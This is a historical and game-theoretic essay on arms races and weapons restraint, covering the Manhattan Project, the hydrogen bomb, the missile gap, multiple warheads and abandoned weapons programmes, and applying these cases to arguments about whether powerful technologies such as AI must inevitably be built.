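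A small change to the equations eliminates arms races. If each state reacts to the gap between the two arsenals instead of the absolute size of its rival's, both arsenals always settle at a stable level. With the numbers used above, that level is 1, however strongly each side reacts to being behind. Richardson rejected this version because arms races do occur, though he had no doubt that this kind of rivalry had some effect.

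Richardson said his equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments sometimes do stop to think, and game theory is a way to work out what they would then choose.

### Two games

Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to build a new weapon. The numbers below show how much each of the four possible results is worth to each state in two different games.

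| Result for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---:|---:|
| It builds alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both refrain | 3 | 4 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| It refrains alone | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by building, whatever the other does. If the other refrains, building gives a payoff of 4 and refraining gives 3. If the other builds, building gives 2 and refraining gives 1. So both build and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had built. Trust does not help in a single round, because even a state that is certain its rival will refrain does better by building.

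The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, which is a worse but surer meal. The payoffs are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that the top two are swapped, so each state would prefer to refrain if the other does and would build only out of fear that the other will.

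How much trust does this take? Let p be the probability that the other side refrains. Refraining is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average, or 1 + 3p. Building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Refraining is better when

1 + 3p > 2 + p

which means that p must be more than 50 percent.

The threshold depends on how bad the outcome is for a state that refrains alone. If that outcome is worth −5, because the state would lose its independence, refraining is the better choice only when p is above 87.5 percent. If it is worth 1.5, because the state could catch up in time, p only has to exceed about 33 percent. This arithmetic underlies Jervis's point about Britain and Austria. Anything that lets a state survive being cheated makes it easier for that state to trust others, even if nobody's intentions have changed.

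It can be hard to tell whether two states are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and governments sometimes don't consider the question. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum therefore favoured building. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. The two games differ in whether a state prefers that outcome to building alone.

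### When the game repeats

States usually face the prisoner's dilemma more than once, which changes their incentives. Suppose each side refrains for as long as the other does, but builds in every later round once the other has built. A state that cheats gains one point in that round, getting 4 instead of 3, but loses one point in each later round, getting 2 instead of 3. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if the state expects at least one more round on average, as it does when the chance of another round is always at least 50 percent.

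For this to work, each side has to detect cheating quickly. If a cheat can go undetected for two rounds, the chance of another round has to be at least 71 percent, which is one reason agreements depend so much on verification. The players must also not know which round is the last. If they do, both will build in that round, so neither has anything to lose by building in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round. Finally, no single round can be decisive, because a state that has already won for good has no reason to fear retaliation. This matters greatly if the first superintelligence would give its owner a permanent lead.

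Jervis suggests splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones. Each side then risks little at any step and can see whether the other has kept its word before taking the next. This repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. It turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, in which the result depends on what each state expects the other to do. If each expects the other to build, both will keep building, because neither can do better by stopping alone.

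### Competition as a filter

Military–economic adaptationism, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed in 2015, describes how competition shapes whole societies over much longer periods than the few years that games and equations cover for a few rivals. Societies differ in their technology and organisation, and some combinations bring more wealth or military power than others. Where competition is intense, societies that decline a useful technology lose wars, territory or influence unless they copy their rivals. Over time, all the remaining societies adopt it, whether or not they like its effects.

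Japan faced a similar pressure in the nineteenth century. After American warships arrived in 1853 to demand that it open its ports, its leaders came to believe that they had to match the Western powers or submit to them. Within a few decades they had abolished the samurai's privileges, raised a conscript army and begun building modern industry. They could have chosen not to, but they thought Japan would then lose the power to make its own choices.

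Dafoe's theory is a form of technological determinism that doesn't assume that machines have a will of their own. He also limits where it applies, mainly by scale. Someone who compares continents over five centuries may see the same few technologies win everywhere, even though a historian who studies ten years of one weapons office will find arguments, accidents and decisions that could have gone otherwise. The Seshat findings about iron and cavalry fit the theory reasonably well.

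The theory is weaker as a guide to any single technology:

- Rivals rarely eliminate modern states. Few countries have disappeared through conquest since 1945, so most of the filtering has to happen through imitation. That depends on what leaders think is useful, and before 1914 they were badly wrong.
- The pressure depends on who the rivals are. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed. Germany and Japan have prospered for decades without nuclear weapons, partly because the United States promised to protect them. States can weaken competition by making alliances and agreements, and the filter then works less well.
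- "Useful" needs a definition that does not refer to survival. Otherwise the theory only tells us that the survivors survived.
- A filter works by trial and error. It can favour a weapon that helps each state against its neighbours while putting all of them at risk, and it cannot correct an error that destroys everyone.

The last objection is a stronger reason not to take comfort from the theory than to reject it. Competition might well lead states to build something disastrous. But the process the theory describes takes centuries and operates only while competition stays intense, so it cannot show that a particular technology must arrive within a decade or two.

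### How often rivals race, and whether they go to war

Arms races seem to be less common than their fame suggests. In 1983 the political scientist Paul Diehl examined 86 disputes between major powers and found that an arms race had preceded only 13. Richardson reviewed historians' accounts of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929 and found that they mentioned an arms race in only ten cases. He suspected that they had missed some, since few historians of the time looked at spending figures.

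Researchers have long disagreed about whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 Michael Wallace reported that 23 of 28 disputes with an arms race had ended in war, compared with 3 of 71 without one. Much of the difference came from the two world wars, which Wallace had split into many separate wars between pairs of countries. In Diehl's count, 3 of the 13 disputes that followed an arms race led to war (23 percent), compared with 9 of the other 73 (12 percent). With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance.

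Susan Sample tried to settle the matter in 1997 by combining several definitions of an arms race with several lists of disputes. She found that disputes are more likely to become wars when the two sides have been in an arms race, though the link is far weaker than Wallace had thought. It is still unclear whether arms races cause wars. Governments that expect to fight buy weapons, so a race may result from a quarrel that would have led to war anyway.

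Caughley (2025), in *Racing Towards Risk*, a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, concludes that nuclear arms races "have not led inexorably to nuclear war", though the Cold War had some highly dangerous moments. Such a race may be most dangerous in its early years, before the rivals have learned to manage crises. India and Pakistan fell into a serious confrontation over Kashmir soon after they acquired nuclear weapons. Nuclear rivals have so far avoided nuclear war, but there have been very few such rivalries, and a single war could have killed many millions of people.

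Caughley also worries that a race between the United States, Russia and China would be harder to end than the Cold War race, which two states could settle by accepting rough equality. The United States might want as many weapons as the other two combined, while Russia and China might each want as many as the United States. Those demands could all be met only if none of the three had any weapons.

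The Cold War arms race only partly fits the pattern of action and reaction. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 weapons in 1967 and stayed below that level while the Soviet one kept growing until 1986, when it reached an estimated 40,000. Jervis's reasoning helps explain why the United States didn't need to keep up. A country with enough missiles on submarines that its enemy cannot find can retaliate after any attack, so it has little military need to match every new warhead. It is harder to explain why either side built so many in the first place. Smith quotes the peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who judged from the histories of individual weapons that the action–reaction account was "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and thought that states arm mainly for reasons of their own.

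## How scientists, armed services and contractors drive weapons programmes

A government can also build a weapon for reasons that have little to do with its rivals. Scientists want to know whether a design will work, armed services want a role in the next war, and contractors want the business. If these pressures can keep a programme going after a rival has dropped out, ending the rivalry may not end the programme. But they come from particular laboratories and offices that a government can overrule or stop funding, a power it does not have over a foreign enemy.

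### The race against a German bomb

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project in 1944 because he feared a German atomic bomb. He had convinced himself that only the threat of retaliation in kind could stop Germany from using one. In an account quoted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005), he said he never imagined that the Allies would use their own bomb, even against Germany.

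Germany was barely competing to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 its army and leading physicists concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. A small programme continued, working mostly on a reactor that never worked. The Allies did not find this out until November 1944, when intelligence officers captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people.

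Rotblat had kept working in case the Germans found a shortcut to the bomb, according to *Joseph Rotblat*, a profile that quotes him. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had given up long before, he resigned and went back to England. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. The American authorities told him not to discuss his reasons, according to a Digital Commonwealth summary of an interview with him, so his departure could hardly influence anyone else.

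Rotblat later described why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan sooner, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

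Leo Szilard, another physicist, had helped to start the project by drafting the letter in which Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb. In a petition dated 17 July 1945, the day after the first test, he and 69 colleagues in Chicago asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had first published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. It sought only to restrain the bomb's use, and its signatories accepted that the danger from Germany had justified the work.

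Bill Joy attributed the decision to continue to momentum, which is partly right. The government had spent nearly two billion dollars, and officials expected Congress to ask what the money had bought. But the United States was also still fighting Japan. Even so, the case shows that the original reason for a weapon can disappear without anyone in charge treating that as a reason to stop.

### The hydrogen bomb

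The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its committee of scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The weapon would use an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, chaired the committee. All eight members present advised against the effort.

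The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the hydrogen bomb project a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. It warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and doubted that the bomb would destroy more area per dollar than existing ones. But it expected that if the bomb worked, adding deuterium would make it as powerful as anyone liked. The members thought such a bomb could only be for killing civilians in vast numbers, and six of them wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide".

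These six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the Super. They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against a Soviet Super. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought a test by a country that broke its word would probably be detectable, even without inspectors.

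None of them proposed stopping the arms race. In the same report, they urged the commission to study how to produce more material for atomic bombs and to step up work on battlefield atomic weapons.

Truman did not take their advice. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence lobbied for the Super, as did Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted it too. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the work would go ahead. His reasoning was a simple case of the security dilemma. According to people present, he asked his advisers whether the Soviets could build such a bomb, and when they said yes he saw no choice.

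Teller's design did not work. In 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate stage of fusion fuel, and Oppenheimer stopped objecting. At a 1954 hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance, Oppenheimer explained that the 1949 programme had made little technical sense, so one could also argue against wanting it. The new design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He said that when people see something technically sweet, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it succeeds. He said the same had happened with the atomic bomb, which matches what Rotblat wrote about his colleagues.

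Oppenheimer was defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb when he made the "technically sweet" remark, which people often quote as if it were a law of scientific behaviour. Technical doubts were safer to admit to than moral ones, though his committee had given both in 1949. Truman had decided that the United States would try to build the bomb a year before the sweet design existed, when the only design was a bad one, so the design's appeal did not determine that decision.

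Soviet physicists had begun work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's announcement. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet physicists, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the majority's hope of leading by example would probably have failed. Fermi and Rabi's plan depended less on Soviet goodwill, since a Soviet test would have released the United States from its pledge. The United States would then have been behind for some years, but it would have had a large stock of atomic bombs to rely on in the meantime.

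### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles much faster than the United States. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record what each part of the government had forecast the year before. The last column gives the true number of Soviet launchers, taken from Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history that the CIA has released.

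| Date | Army and Navy forecast | CIA forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mid-1961 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 4 |
| Mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 91 |

The forecasts suited the interests of the services that made them. The Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy American bomber bases, which would mean the Air Force needed more missiles and bombers. The Army and Navy forecast that the Soviet Union would threaten only cities in 1961. The August 1960 estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say served the short-term interests of the individual services.

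But self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, since even the lowest forecast for 1961 was more than ten times too high. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing the missiles. The rocket it had tested was powerful but a poor weapon, because its fuel could not stay in the tank for long and each launch site needed enormous support facilities. So the Soviet leaders built only four launchers and waited for a better missile. American analysts saw the tests continue and reasonably assumed that deployment would follow.

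Contractors also contributed to the estimates. The panel that advised the CIA in August 1959 included men from Hughes Aircraft and Sylvania, along with the officers in charge of American missile programmes. These members had a strong incentive to exaggerate, yet the panel was the first to conclude that the Soviet programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace. The Soviets had carried out only 15 tests since the panel's last meeting, at which it had predicted 20 to 30. The panel still thought the Soviets might have as many as 500 missiles by late 1962.

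The analysts disagreed most about how to interpret a lack of evidence. The CIA's missile specialists calculated that a large programme would need up to half a million construction workers, and they could not explain why they saw no sign of them. The Air Force argued that the missing evidence proved only that American intelligence was not finding it. This argument is almost impossible to rebut without better information, and people who now claim that a rival is racing to build AI can use it just as easily.

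Better information began to arrive in August 1960, when a satellite brought back the first usable photographs. The following spring a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told his American and British handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. In September 1961 *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961) lowered the official estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force still estimated about 50. By then John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, was president, and the United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. That programme could still have been cut when the estimate fell, but cutting it had become difficult.

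### York on technical enthusiasm and the worst case

Herbert York joined the Manhattan Project at 21, later became the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and ran the Pentagon's research at the end of the 1950s. In 1970 he turned against much of what he had helped build. In *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations* (York, 1970), he told senators how the United States had come to put several warheads on one missile.

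In 1955 the Army asked Bell Telephone Laboratories whether it was possible to shoot down a missile. Bell said yes, and the Army began a missile defence project. In 1958 a Pentagon committee pointed out that an attacker could defeat such a defence with decoys or multiple warheads. By 1960 the designers of American missiles were working on ways to do so, partly because the Soviet Union was developing defences of its own. Several warheads aimed at one area would have been enough to defeat a defence, but the designers soon found a way to aim each at a separate target. According to York, they did this because separate targeting made the attack more flexible and the defence harder, and because its greater complexity and expense gave engineers a better way of displaying "their technological virtuosity".

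York argued that up to this point the contest was largely between two groups of Americans. Around 1965 the Soviet Union began to deploy interceptors, and the United States decided to deploy the new warheads in response. The Soviet Union ended up with about 70 interceptors around Moscow, while the American response would add about 5,000 warheads. The Soviets then tested multiple warheads of their own, and American officials cited these as the reason for a new missile defence.

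Worst-case planning explains how the numbers could grow so lopsided. Suppose the United States wants to stop an attack by 50 to 100 Chinese missiles. China could aim them all at one small area, and each interceptor protects only a small area, so a cautious American planner asks for thousands of interceptors across the whole country. A cautious Soviet planner has to assume that all the interceptors work and that an American first strike has already destroyed much of his force, so he asks for many more warheads than there are interceptors. Both planners are being reasonable, but a threat from at most 100 missiles has led two other countries to add thousands of weapons.

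The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, objects that stories like this portray America's opponents as "benign cogs" who build only because the United States does. The objection has some merit, because York said that the Soviet multiple-warhead programme was "probably stimulated" by the American one but offered no evidence from the Soviet side. According to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Soviet records that became available much later suggest that the main decisions came out of a fierce argument among Soviet officials, who called it the "small civil war". This weakens York's picture of two countries reacting to each other, but it suggests that internal politics mattered in Moscow too.

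York was also wrong that missile defence and multiple warheads were inseparable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences strictly, yet both kept adding multiple warheads, which had begun as a way of getting through such defences. By the mid-1970s the United States had about 2,200 warheads on its land-based missiles. The original reason for multiple warheads had mostly gone and others had replaced it, as happened with the atomic bomb once the threat of a German one faded.

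### Who wanted accurate missiles?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made the strongest case that institutions choose the direction of weapons technology. His *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) argues that it is a mistake to regard improvements in missile accuracy as natural or inevitable, even though they came so steadily that they can look that way. York calculated that the ratio of miss distance to range fell by a factor of 400 between 1944 and 1970.

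Most long-range missiles use inertial guidance, which calculates a missile's position from its accelerations, without any outside signal. The physicist Peter Zimmerman recounts in his 1992 review of the book for *Physics Today* that this seemed impossible in 1945. To subtract the pull of gravity, the system must determine which way is down. But an instrument in a closed box cannot distinguish gravity from acceleration, so a plumb line in an accelerating vehicle points the wrong way. Engineers solved this by making gyroscopes and accelerometers behave as if they were attached to an imaginary plumb line as long as the Earth's radius. The bob of such a line would stay at the centre of the Earth however the top moved, so the line would always point straight down.

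People worked on missile guidance for decades because someone was willing to pay. The US Air Force wanted to hit missile silos and air bases, and Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT supplied it with better guidance for each generation of missiles. The guidance system for the MX missile existed before the Air Force had chosen the missile, according to the American Physical Society's *Reviews* (1994). The US Navy intended its submarine missiles for cities and opposed efforts to make them more accurate. Radio, inertial and stellar guidance all had supporters. Zimmerman was persuaded that different choices could have produced cheaper, less accurate missiles, and perhaps a more stable balance between the two sides.

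The obvious reply is that the Soviet Union, with quite different institutions, also made its missiles more accurate. Podvig's figures from Soviet archives show the typical miss distance falling from about 960 metres for a missile that entered service in 1971 to 650 to 700 metres for those of the mid-1970s, 350 to 430 metres for those of 1979, and 220 metres for the best missiles of 1988. By the K formula, the whole improvement makes a warhead of the same yield about 19 times as effective against a silo. Even the US Navy's missiles became more accurate. As their range grew, they needed better guidance just to stay as accurate as before, and in 1990 the Navy deployed the Trident II, which could threaten silos.

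This reply is good evidence against the idea that only one laboratory and one air force pursued accuracy. It is weaker evidence for a natural path, because the two countries were hardly independent. Both started from the German V-2, and each watched the other closely. Soviet engineers also arrived at different technical solutions and moved more slowly than Americans feared. American intelligence credited the 1979 missiles with an accuracy of 220 to 280 metres, which the Soviet Union did not reach until 1988, with missiles it had only decided to develop in 1983. The two countries probably moved in the same direction mainly because both governments wanted to put many small warheads on each missile, which made accuracy matter more.

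China had a different aim and less need for accuracy. At the end of the twentieth century it still had only about twenty missiles that could reach the continental United States, with large warheads suited to destroying cities. Lack of money and technical skill may explain this as well as choice does, so it is not clear evidence of restraint. But it does show that a nuclear power with two much stronger rivals could go for decades without following their example.

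## Weapons that were never built or were given up

China built a bomb, but most states that could have built one never did, and the nuclear powers gave up several weapons that their own laboratories wanted. These cases are the main evidence against step 4 of the argument from weapons, the claim that someone will build a powerful technology whatever anyone prefers. The usual reply, that states give up only what they do not need, is right for many of these cases.

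### The nuclear powers that never appeared

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it could, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. He was generalizing from three or four countries. Canada, which had helped with the Manhattan Project and ran a reactor that produced plutonium, was arguably already a counterexample.

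In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). He was relying on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that could test a first bomb within about six years (reproduced in Lavoy 2004, *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*).

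| Country | Years to a first test (1963 estimate) | Motivation (1963 estimate) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Never built one |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Gave up in 1968 |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Built one secretly in 1967 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built one |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
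| Italy | 5–6 | Low | Never built one |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built one |

Only three of the eight countries ever built a bomb. McNamara's estimates of motivation predicted which three fairly well, but his estimates of ability were a poor guide. The two countries with the strongest motives built theirs first, and India followed after China's test gave it a reason to. Kennedy's forecast was wrong mainly because he assumed that countries able to build a bomb would decide to do so.

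Officials repeatedly overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread. After China's test, a US government committee warned that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return", according to the Office of the Historian's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to build a bomb. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so since. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about thirty have at some time been able to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, the two ways to make fuel for a bomb.

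How many states started down this road and turned back? Maas, writing on Verfassungsblog, counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. A more careful dataset supports the total but changes the picture. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, finds that 31 countries at least explored the idea, 17 launched a programme and 10 acquired weapons they could deliver. (Another summary of the same paper by Bleek puts the number of programmes at 16.)

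Most states that considered building nuclear weapons never acquired them, but most that launched a programme did. Some of the programmes that failed did not end by choice. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Only one of the ten countries that acquired nuclear weapons later gave them up. The nuclear record is therefore much more encouraging for restraining technologies that governments are still considering than for those they are already building.

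### Sweden

Sweden came closer to building an atomic bomb than most of the countries that gave up the effort. Its military leaders asked for a study of atomic weapons within weeks of Hiroshima. The state then set up a company to build reactors that could run on Sweden's own natural uranium and provide both electricity and plutonium. By 1955 the defence research agency had concluded that it could make a weapon if it had the plutonium, and its scientists planned an arsenal of 100 tactical bombs, according to Jonter (2019), *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*.

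Sweden's commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, called publicly for the bomb in 1954, chiefly for use against an invasion, and the Conservative Party supported him. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, also leaned towards it at first. But his Social Democrats were split, and the leader of the party's women's federation, Inga Thorsson, threatened to campaign publicly against the bomb. Erlander responded by putting off the decision, arguing that Sweden did not yet know enough and should not complicate the disarmament talks between the superpowers.

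The delay suited both sides, because opponents could campaign while supporters went on preparing. In 1958 parliament funded research on protection against nuclear attack, and the research agency used this as cover to keep studying weapon designs and costs. But the delay helped the opponents more. In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes wanted the bomb and 36 percent did not. By 1965 only 17 percent wanted it and 69 percent were against it.

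Sweden's armed services also lost interest in the bomb. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money, and the air force worried that the bomb would take money from its new fighter. The services' self-interest therefore worked against the bomb, whereas in the United States the same sort of self-interest had pushed up estimates of Soviet missiles.

The United States also discouraged Sweden from building nuclear weapons. It cut the price of enriched uranium, which made another kind of reactor cheaper to run, and sold the uranium only to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. It also let Sweden buy and build American missiles, which gave Washington leverage. In 1960 the National Security Council wrote that the United States should be ready to help Sweden against a Soviet attack. Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedes, but their commanders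 came to believe that American nuclear weapons protected them.

By 1961 Prime Minister Tage Erlander had decided that nuclear weapons would make Sweden less safe. Swedish leaders feared that the weapons would attract a Soviet attack in a war between the superpowers, according to the Stimson Center's *Atomic Bombast*, an account of research by the analyst Paul Cole. They also could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons all at once. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter 2010) concludes that the country still lacked a plant to extract plutonium and a reliable supply of heavy water for its reactors, but could have produced weapons within a few years.

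Danger, cost, politics and American pressure all played a part, and I doubt anyone could say which was decisive.

 Erlander's patience mattered too, because an early vote might well have gone the other way.

### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. American intelligence judged in 1966 that South Africa would need substantial outside help to get a bomb. According to Lavoy, it began a crash programme in 1973 and produced six bombs that aircraft could deliver.

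South Africa's apartheid government was isolated and feared Soviet-backed forces in the region, especially the Cuban troops in Angola. It planned to reveal its six nuclear bombs in a crisis so that the United States would step in to prevent their use.

F. W. de Klerk ended South Africa's nuclear weapons programme soon after he became president in 1989, but told the public only in 1993, after technicians had dismantled the bombs. South Africa kept the enriched uranium. The bombs had already lost most of their purpose when he ended the programme, because Cuba had agreed to withdraw from Angola and the Soviet Union was retreating from Africa. De Klerk also wanted to end his country's isolation, and some observers suspect that his government did not want to leave the bombs to its successors. These motives support the sceptic's case, but the decision is also evidence that a new leader can dismantle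 a finished arsenal despite the money spent and the people whose careers depend on it.

### Weapons the great powers dropped

In 1954 Edward Teller proposed a bomb of 10,000 megatons, 200 times as powerful as the largest ever tested. It was probably feasible, since designers can add further stages to a hydrogen bomb. But the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its yield, so Teller's bomb, with 10,000 times the yield of a one-megaton bomb, would have destroyed only about 460 times the area. The actual area would have been even smaller, because much of the energy would have escaped into space. The bomb would also have weighed more than a thousand tonnes, far too heavy for any aircraft to carry. The government's scientific advisers showed little interest.

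AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* says test bans helped keep nuclear bombs from getting bigger after 1961. The bans may have helped a little, since nobody can test a giant bomb underground, but by then the nuclear powers had better uses for their money.

Radiological weapons would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, to poison troops or make ground unusable. The idea appealed to planners in the 1940s, when atomic bombs were scarce. The US Army tested such munitions in the Utah desert, and Britain and the Soviet Union were also interested. All three countries gave up on the idea. The most dangerous materials decay quickly, so an army cannot store them for long, and making them takes up reactors that could produce plutonium. Crews would also have needed heavy shielding from their own weapons.

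The nuclear-powered cruise missile got much further. In an ordinary ramjet, the missile's own speed forces air in at the front, burning fuel heats the air, and the hot air rushes out at the back. From 1957, engineers at the Livermore laboratory worked on replacing the fuel with a small reactor. Such a missile could have flown for days at low altitude and three times the speed of sound, dropping hydrogen bombs on the way. In May 1964, the engineers ran a full-scale reactor at full power for about five minutes on the ground in Nevada.

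The Pentagon cancelled the project six weeks later. Ballistic missiles could already reach the Soviet Union in half an hour, and nothing could stop them. The unshielded reactor would have exposed people under its path to radiation, including those in allied countries, and no one could think of a safe place for a test flight. Some officials also feared that the Soviet Union would copy the weapon. The danger contributed to the decision, but the Pentagon might have accepted it if it had had no other way to reach its targets.

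President Reagan's plans for missile defence in the 1980s included two space weapons. One, Excalibur, would have used a nuclear explosion to power X-ray lasers. Tests gave disputed results, and the device never worked. The other, Brilliant Pebbles, would have put thousands of small satellites into orbit, each able to find a rising missile and ram it. A satellite in low orbit spends little time over any one place, so a defender needs many satellites for each missile it wants to stop.

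The Clinton administration cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993. The Soviet Union no longer existed, the system was expensive, and the 1972 treaty on missile defences prohibited it. Engineers had not established whether it would work.

Richard Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons is more impressive, because the United States had a working arsenal. Field trials suggested that germs could make people ill over large areas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option. Nixon's advisers feared that others would copy the weapons, as Bill Joy noted, and thought nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack.

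The United States also stopped trying to use the weather as a weapon. From 1967 its aircraft seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to try to wash out North Vietnam's supply roads, though it was never clear how much extra rain this produced. The flights stopped in 1972, after journalists exposed them and several years before governments concluded a treaty. This timing suggests that a treaty did not end the programme, although Verfassungsblog credits treaties with ending such programmes.

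### Did Japan give up the gun?

Verfassungsblog also lists a 250-year firearms ban under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from the early seventeenth century until 1868. The popular version of this story comes from *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by the American writer Noel Perrin. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. The shoguns then restricted gunmaking, and warriors went back to the sword.

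Historians now reject much of this. The shoguns licensed gunsmiths and made owners register their guns, but they did not abolish firearms. Regional lords kept arsenals, and samurai went on studying gunnery. The historian David Howell has shown that guns were common in the countryside, where farmers used them to keep boar and deer off their crops.

Japan's rapid improvement of guns for war did stop for a long time. The shoguns had defeated their rivals, and after they crushed a rebellion in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries. The improvement resumed almost at once when Western rivals appeared in 1853. Japan therefore shows what happens when rivalry stops, and is a poor example of a state declining a weapon it needed.

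### Only what they did not need?

A sceptic can explain most of these cases without mentioning restraint. Sweden thought it had American protection. South Africa's enemies were withdrawing. The Pentagon already had ballistic missiles, and Nixon already had the hydrogen bomb. Governments that believed their survival depended on nuclear weapons accepted almost any hardship to build them. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, said his people would eat grass or leaves if necessary to get a bomb. North Korea continued its programme despite sanctions and extreme poverty. On this view, governments gave up only weapons that were not worth much to them, so these cases are not evidence about a technology that would make its owner far stronger than everyone else.

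The objection that states give up only weapons they do not need is serious, but it can easily become circular. If the only evidence that a state did not need a weapon is that it gave the weapon up, no case could ever count against the objection. A fair test has to rely on how valuable people thought the weapon was before the state gave it up.

The sceptic is right that some of the weapons had little value by that test. Teller's bomb would have been a worse way to destroy cities than using many smaller bombs. Radiological weapons were awkward and expensive, and Excalibur did not work. South Africa's bombs had once been of some value to its government, but they were worth much less by 1989.

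Other weapons were useful, but something else could do the same job. These include the nuclear-powered cruise missile, American biological weapons, the Swedish nuclear bomb, and the bombs that West Germany and Japan never built, since the United States had promised to defend both. The sceptic is only half right about this group. The need was real, and governments met it in another way, sometimes because a foreign power had deliberately arranged the alternative. As Asterisk explains, American guarantees reduced what an ally could gain from a bomb, while export controls and the threat of sanctions made building one harder and riskier. How much a state needs a weapon therefore depends partly on policy, which weakens the claim that the weapon will arrive whatever people prefer.

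South Korea is probably the hardest of these cases for a sceptic to explain. Its neighbour North Korea is hostile and has nuclear weapons, its own industry could probably build a bomb within a few years, and polls regularly show that most South Koreans want one. Its governments have so far relied instead on an American promise to defend the country, which suggests that a substitute for the bomb can be enough even when many citizens doubt it.

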